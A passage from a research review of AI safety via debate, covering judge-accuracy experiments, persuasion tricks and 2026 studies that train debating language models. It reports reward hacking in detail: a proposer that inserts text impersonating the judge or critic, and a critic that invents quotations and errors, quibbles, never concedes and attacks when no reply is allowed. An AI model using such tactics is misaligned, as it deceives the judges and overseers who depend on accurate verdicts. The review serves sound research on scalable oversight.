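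Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment collected 507 human judgments across five arrangements.

The 16-point gain probably makes debate look better than it was. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so its judges would have improved on average just by becoming unsure and guessing again. The two groups ended about nine points apart. Even after a debate, judges were wrong more than four times in ten, which would make their verdicts a very noisy reward.

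Judges who were more confident were also more often right. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges who had read a debate on the question they were answering, including those who later discussed it in groups. These judges were right 61.3% of the time. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. A developer could discard the less confident verdicts, but would lose most of the training data.

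Combining judges' verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues pooled the human verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion between judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

AI judges had mixed results. When not instructed to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was just short of statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models could already answer many of the questions, so they had less to gain.

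Telling an AI judge to start from a false belief made some of the results worse. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterward. The model may partly have been obeying the instruction, which was both to answer from its assigned view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons.

Panels of AI judges were vulnerable to the shared errors that worry Voudouris and colleagues. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the correct view abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone was wrong switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring a unanimous decision lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

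Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that used different models. Carro and colleagues also gave these judges different personal backgrounds, so either kind of variety could explain the gain. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no reliable difference. The results support diverse juries more than large ones, though nobody in the experiment was trying to fool the whole jury.

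### Do rhetorical tricks work?

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested persuasion directly. They asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit, with a bonus for the right answer. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a trick that should have made no difference to the verdict:

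- anchoring the judge on an early piece of information
- a logical fallacy
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length

The tricks appeared equally often on the true and false sides, so Liu and colleagues could separate the tricks' effect from the strength of the case. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

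Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges. An opponent that pointed out the trick might therefore have removed much of its effect, but opponents had no chance to do so because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the arguments of the side using the trick. They also kept only manipulated debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. The result shows that people are susceptible to these tricks when nobody mentions them, but it doesn't test whether debate can defeat them.

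Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This could be a serious bias toward the first speaker, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were easier.

An AI judge's verdict can also depend on who argues the case. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* describes a test in which 20 AI systems judged mock court cases, and the stronger advocate model won between 58% and 71% of them on average. These figures do not show that the verdicts became less accurate, because a stronger advocate may find better arguments.

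### Why success with untrained debaters is not enough

None of the 2026 experiments described here trained the debaters to win. Carro and colleagues gave each debater a position to defend, and Elasky and colleagues let critics say what they believed. Both studies measured how judges respond to arguments current models produce when asked. The sceptic worries about the arguments models would produce after thousands of rounds of training that rewarded winning.

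Judges who do well with untrained debaters could do badly with trained ones. As a made-up example, suppose judges rule correctly in 80% of ordinary debates, but one misleading tactic beats the truth 90% of the time. If untrained debaters use it in one debate in a hundred, overall accuracy falls only to 79.3%, and an experiment would probably miss the difference. Training rewards the tactic whenever it wins, so it could become common. If dishonest debaters used it every time and their opponents learned no answer to it, judges would be right in only 10% of debates.

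The same doubt applies to the findings of Elasky and colleagues. In the pairings where debate worked, judges scored within three points of their critics, so their verdicts were about as reliable as the critic's own opinion. Such verdicts are useful as long as the critic says what it believes. But a critic trained to win might learn to say whatever the judge finds convincing, which would make it a much worse source for the judge to rely on.

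Training could also make debate work better than these experiments suggest. Honest debaters might learn to choose better quotations, which would correct the most common cause of error that Khan and colleagues found. They might also learn to point out jargon and fallacies, which the fixed opponents in Liu and colleagues' experiment could not do. It is less clear how training would help with the logic puzzles in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where the honest debater often explained the flaw correctly but failed to convince the judge.

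Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a judge's safety, because a debater can influence what else the judge learns during the debate even when the verdict is correct.

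## What debaters learned when they were trained

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to win debates about stories the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but there was no similar gain from training consultants. Refutation seemed to contribute little, because the judge did just as well with one-turn debates in which neither side could answer the other.

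Each debater in that experiment had to defend an assigned answer, so training could not teach a model to choose true answers. In 2026, researchers began training models that chose their own answers.

### Better answers and worse verdicts

A team that posted its results on LessWrong trained copies of the open model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics. One copy, the proposer, solved a problem, and another, the critic, commented on the solution. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether the solution was right. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the critic, and the critic then gave a final response.

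With this judge, proposers that faced a critic became more accurate than proposers trained on the judge's verdict alone, though less accurate than those trained on the true answers. When a copy of Qwen3-30B was the judge, the critic made no clear difference, because that judge could already recognize nearly every correct solution.

The weak judge's verdicts got worse even though the answers improved. In the longer game, the verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also worked on the stronger judge, but more slowly.

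The judge can become less accurate while training still favors correct solutions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the judge at first approves 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and later only 20% and 5%. If 80% of solutions are correct, the share of right verdicts falls from 86% to 35%. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to be approved as a wrong one, so training still rewards correctness. That incentive would disappear if the critic learned to get every solution rejected.

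The team blamed two of its own rules. The critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had no reason to admit that a solution was right. The critic also spoke last. Possible remedies include penalizing the critic when the proposer can show that an attack is baseless, and having both sides give their final statements at the same time. The team did not know whether these changes would keep working or whether critics would find new tricks.

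These results come from a single random seed. The team also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic, and did not test a fixed critic. Researchers at Google DeepMind add another reservation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Some of the improvement may come from learning to work within that limit, although this would not explain why proposers with a critic improved more.

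### A critic that kept the judge reliable

The DeepMind researchers used harder problems and stronger models. The "RLAIF" in their title stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts determine another's reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward by exploiting errors in the verdicts.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. The model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticizes her solution. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained further. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than Alice could at the start, but Alice soon overtook it.

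In each debate, the judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run where an answer checker replaced the judge.

| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
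|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 0.45

This percentage is uncertain because the 77.3% comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one percentage point higher, the critic would have closed about 37% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point lower, about 57%.

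Training with a critic and training without one differed more after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice's accuracy leveled off near its peak. She didn't impersonate the judge or Bob late in training, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

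The judge also stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The DeepMind researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Plain accuracy is less informative here, because a judge that approved almost everything would look accurate once most answers were right. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed about the same with one. A developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so training that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than the two extra points.

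Alice also learned more slowly than the model without a critic, which may explain some of this stability by delaying reward hacking. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained her to solve problems. But other attempts to protect the judge from reward hacking failed. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy.

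### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate produced these results only when Bob had to be brief. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor length. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the DeepMind team's post on the work. The researchers prevented this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty. They concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless the rules restrict the players.

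A word limit also restricts honest critics. Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and if he cannot explain it within the limit, the judge may approve a wrong answer. The limit suits contest mathematics better than a long research report, where a single flaw might take pages to explain.

Even with the limit, Bob was only partly honest. He often pointed out steps Alice had skipped or claims she had not justified, but he also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he frequently conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He ended up behaving the same way whether his instructions were to confirm correct solutions as an "Honest Broker" or to present the strongest case against Alice.

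This happens because the scoring rewards quibbling over conceding. Bob gets nothing if he concedes and all eight votes go to Alice, but he gets 0.125 if he quibbles and changes one vote. A quibble therefore raises his expected score whenever it has any chance of swaying the judge, and an instruction to be honest doesn't change that.

The DeepMind researchers accept Bob's dishonesty as long as Alice learns to give answers that survive his attacks. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they compare Bob to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. This is a narrower aim than the 2018 proposal's hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth.

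Alice and Bob are the same model, so the model might also use tactics it learned as Bob in other roles. Training rewarded Bob for bold type, capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws. The researchers want debate mainly because of a similar risk, that rewarding a model for cheating might teach it to cheat elsewhere. They leave tests for deception and related behavior to future work.

### Weaker judges and dishonest starts

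Bob became more dishonest when the judge was weaker. In another experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob then made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Even so, the judge's verdicts remained more reliable than they were with no critic.

Letting Alice reply helped further. Her accuracy rose nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But her replies were not models of honest argument, because she accused Bob of misconduct and she too used capital letters. The normal judge did no better when Alice could reply, perhaps because its verdicts were already reliable.

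The researchers also tested whether training could correct a debater that started out dishonest. They told Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did, once writing that she "was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This counts against the fear that debaters will keep their initial strategy. But the test was mild, because Alice already knew how to solve many of the problems and only had to ignore a prompt. The lie in the toy game is harder to train away because the critic must learn a refutation it doesn't yet have.

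Bob did not recover in the same way. When told to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept falling for them. Alice's accuracy still improved. Training therefore corrected a dishonest instruction only when honesty was rewarded more than lying.

### Had the debaters reached an equilibrium?

Two debaters' win rates stay steady if both improve at the same pace, so a steady win rate does not show that they have stopped learning. The DeepMind researchers therefore matched each version of Alice or Bob against versions of the other from the same point in training and from 5% of the run earlier and later.

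Newer versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until training was about 40% complete, while newer versions of Bob improved against the same Alice for only roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycle in which one strategy beat another and then lost to a third. Alice's accuracy on new problems also leveled off at about 40%.

The game had apparently settled into a pattern where Alice gave mostly correct answers and Bob rarely admitted they were correct. Either of the sceptics' doubts could explain this. Refusing to concede may be Bob's best strategy with this judge, in which case more training would not make him more honest. Or there may have been better critiques that Bob never tried during training.

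Another experiment suggests that the judge was at least part of the problem. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to say whether a solution was right when they rewarded him for that, and did it well, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. Bob could evidently recognize more than he could get the judge to accept. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

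The comparison between versions cannot show that Alice and Bob were at equilibrium, because each played only against opponents from nearby points in the same training run, and those opponents had learned much the same things. Comparing versions so close together could also miss a long cycle, in which a strategy from early in training would beat one from the end.

A stricter test freezes one player and trains a new opponent to beat it, much as Buhl and colleagues suggested for debate. *NashPG* (2025) uses this method for games too large to solve exactly. Trained policies often do poorly on this test. In one comparison of training methods in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), new opponents eventually learned to beat every policy more than half the time, so none was close to equilibrium. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), the simplest form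 of self-play is not guaranteed to converge and can produce catastrophic results.

A highly skilled system can still have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. The weakness remained after KataGo trained against the attack. A trained Alice might have a similar weakness that Bob never found, and the DeepMind experiments did not include a new opponent trained to look for one.

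### Does the critic need training?

Training debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead used best-of-N selection to study what optimization does to a debate. This method generates many responses and keeps the one that scores best. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The group could then select more strongly for good solutions, good critiques or both, without changing any model.

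The tests covered 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critique reversed this. On the visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so selecting with a weak judge does not always reduce accuracy. Letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

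However, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques barely improved accuracy over using an ordinary critique. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the most damaging one helped little, except on programming problems where the proposer could reply. If this also held for training, a developer could use a fixed critic and avoid teaching a model to attack everything.

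In preliminary runs, the DeepMind researchers found that a fixed critic worked no better than no critic, the opposite of Arcadia Alignment's result. They concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. The difference may come from the kind of optimization. Best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. Training can discover such a trick, and a fixed critic never learns to expose it. Arcadia Alignment also used few questions and relatively mild selection, and it does not consider its result on critics conclusive.

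One of its examples shows how a critique can win for a bad reason. A program had to compute how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree. For a tree with a center and two branches of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because the walker needs one step to reach a branch, one to return, and an average of three more to reach the other branch. An ordinary critique calculated 6, so it found no counterexample, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of winning. The more successful critique calculated 4 and concluded that the formula was wrong, and the judge gave the solution no chance of winning. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a critic successfully computing a counterexample. The formula does fail for this tree, but the judge did not detect that the critic's figure was also wrong.

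### Prover-estimator debate in practice

Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits her argument into parts and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. In *When Debate Fails*, they reported that neither side learned much, and argued that rewarding honest equilibria does not necessarily make them learnable through gradient training.

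The experiments used reading-comprehension questions and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Stronger commercial models checked the final subclaims. Bob's estimates did not steadily improve, and his accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, he gave nearly every subclaim an estimate close to 50%, even though he could read the passage. Alice often produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim she was supposed to defend.

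These failures are weak evidence about what successful training would produce. Guan and Hou measured how far Alice's behavior moved from the original model's, and the distance stayed almost flat. Alice had barely changed, so it cannot have learned a dishonest strategy in place of an honest one. With the smallest model, the schedule allowed at most 100 rounds of training and updated Alice only once every five, or about 20 times in all.

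The experiment also did not test the protocol against obfuscated arguments, the problem it was designed to solve. The debates were too shallow for long arguments of this kind, and Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation. The models that checked the final subclaims gave inconsistent rewards. Bob learned directly from the checked answers, whereas in the original protocol his score is the opposite of Alice's. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. They say their results do not refute the protocol.

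A more modest version of their claim has better support. Lechner and colleagues, whose small examples show that debaters can miss an honest winning strategy, also proved that a few bad verdicts can do lasting damage. For any number *d* above one, they construct a problem that debaters can learn with at most *d* wrong answers if the judge never errs. If the judge errs in *k* rounds, the number of wrong answers can grow in proportion to *d* × *k*. A learner that sees the correct answer after every guess does much better, because its error rate eventually approaches the rate of bad feedback.

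That result describes the worst case, and real training can go better. In DeepMind's main experiment, Alice kept her accuracy even though the judge made mistakes throughout. But a critic with 150 words could only occasionally overpower that judge.
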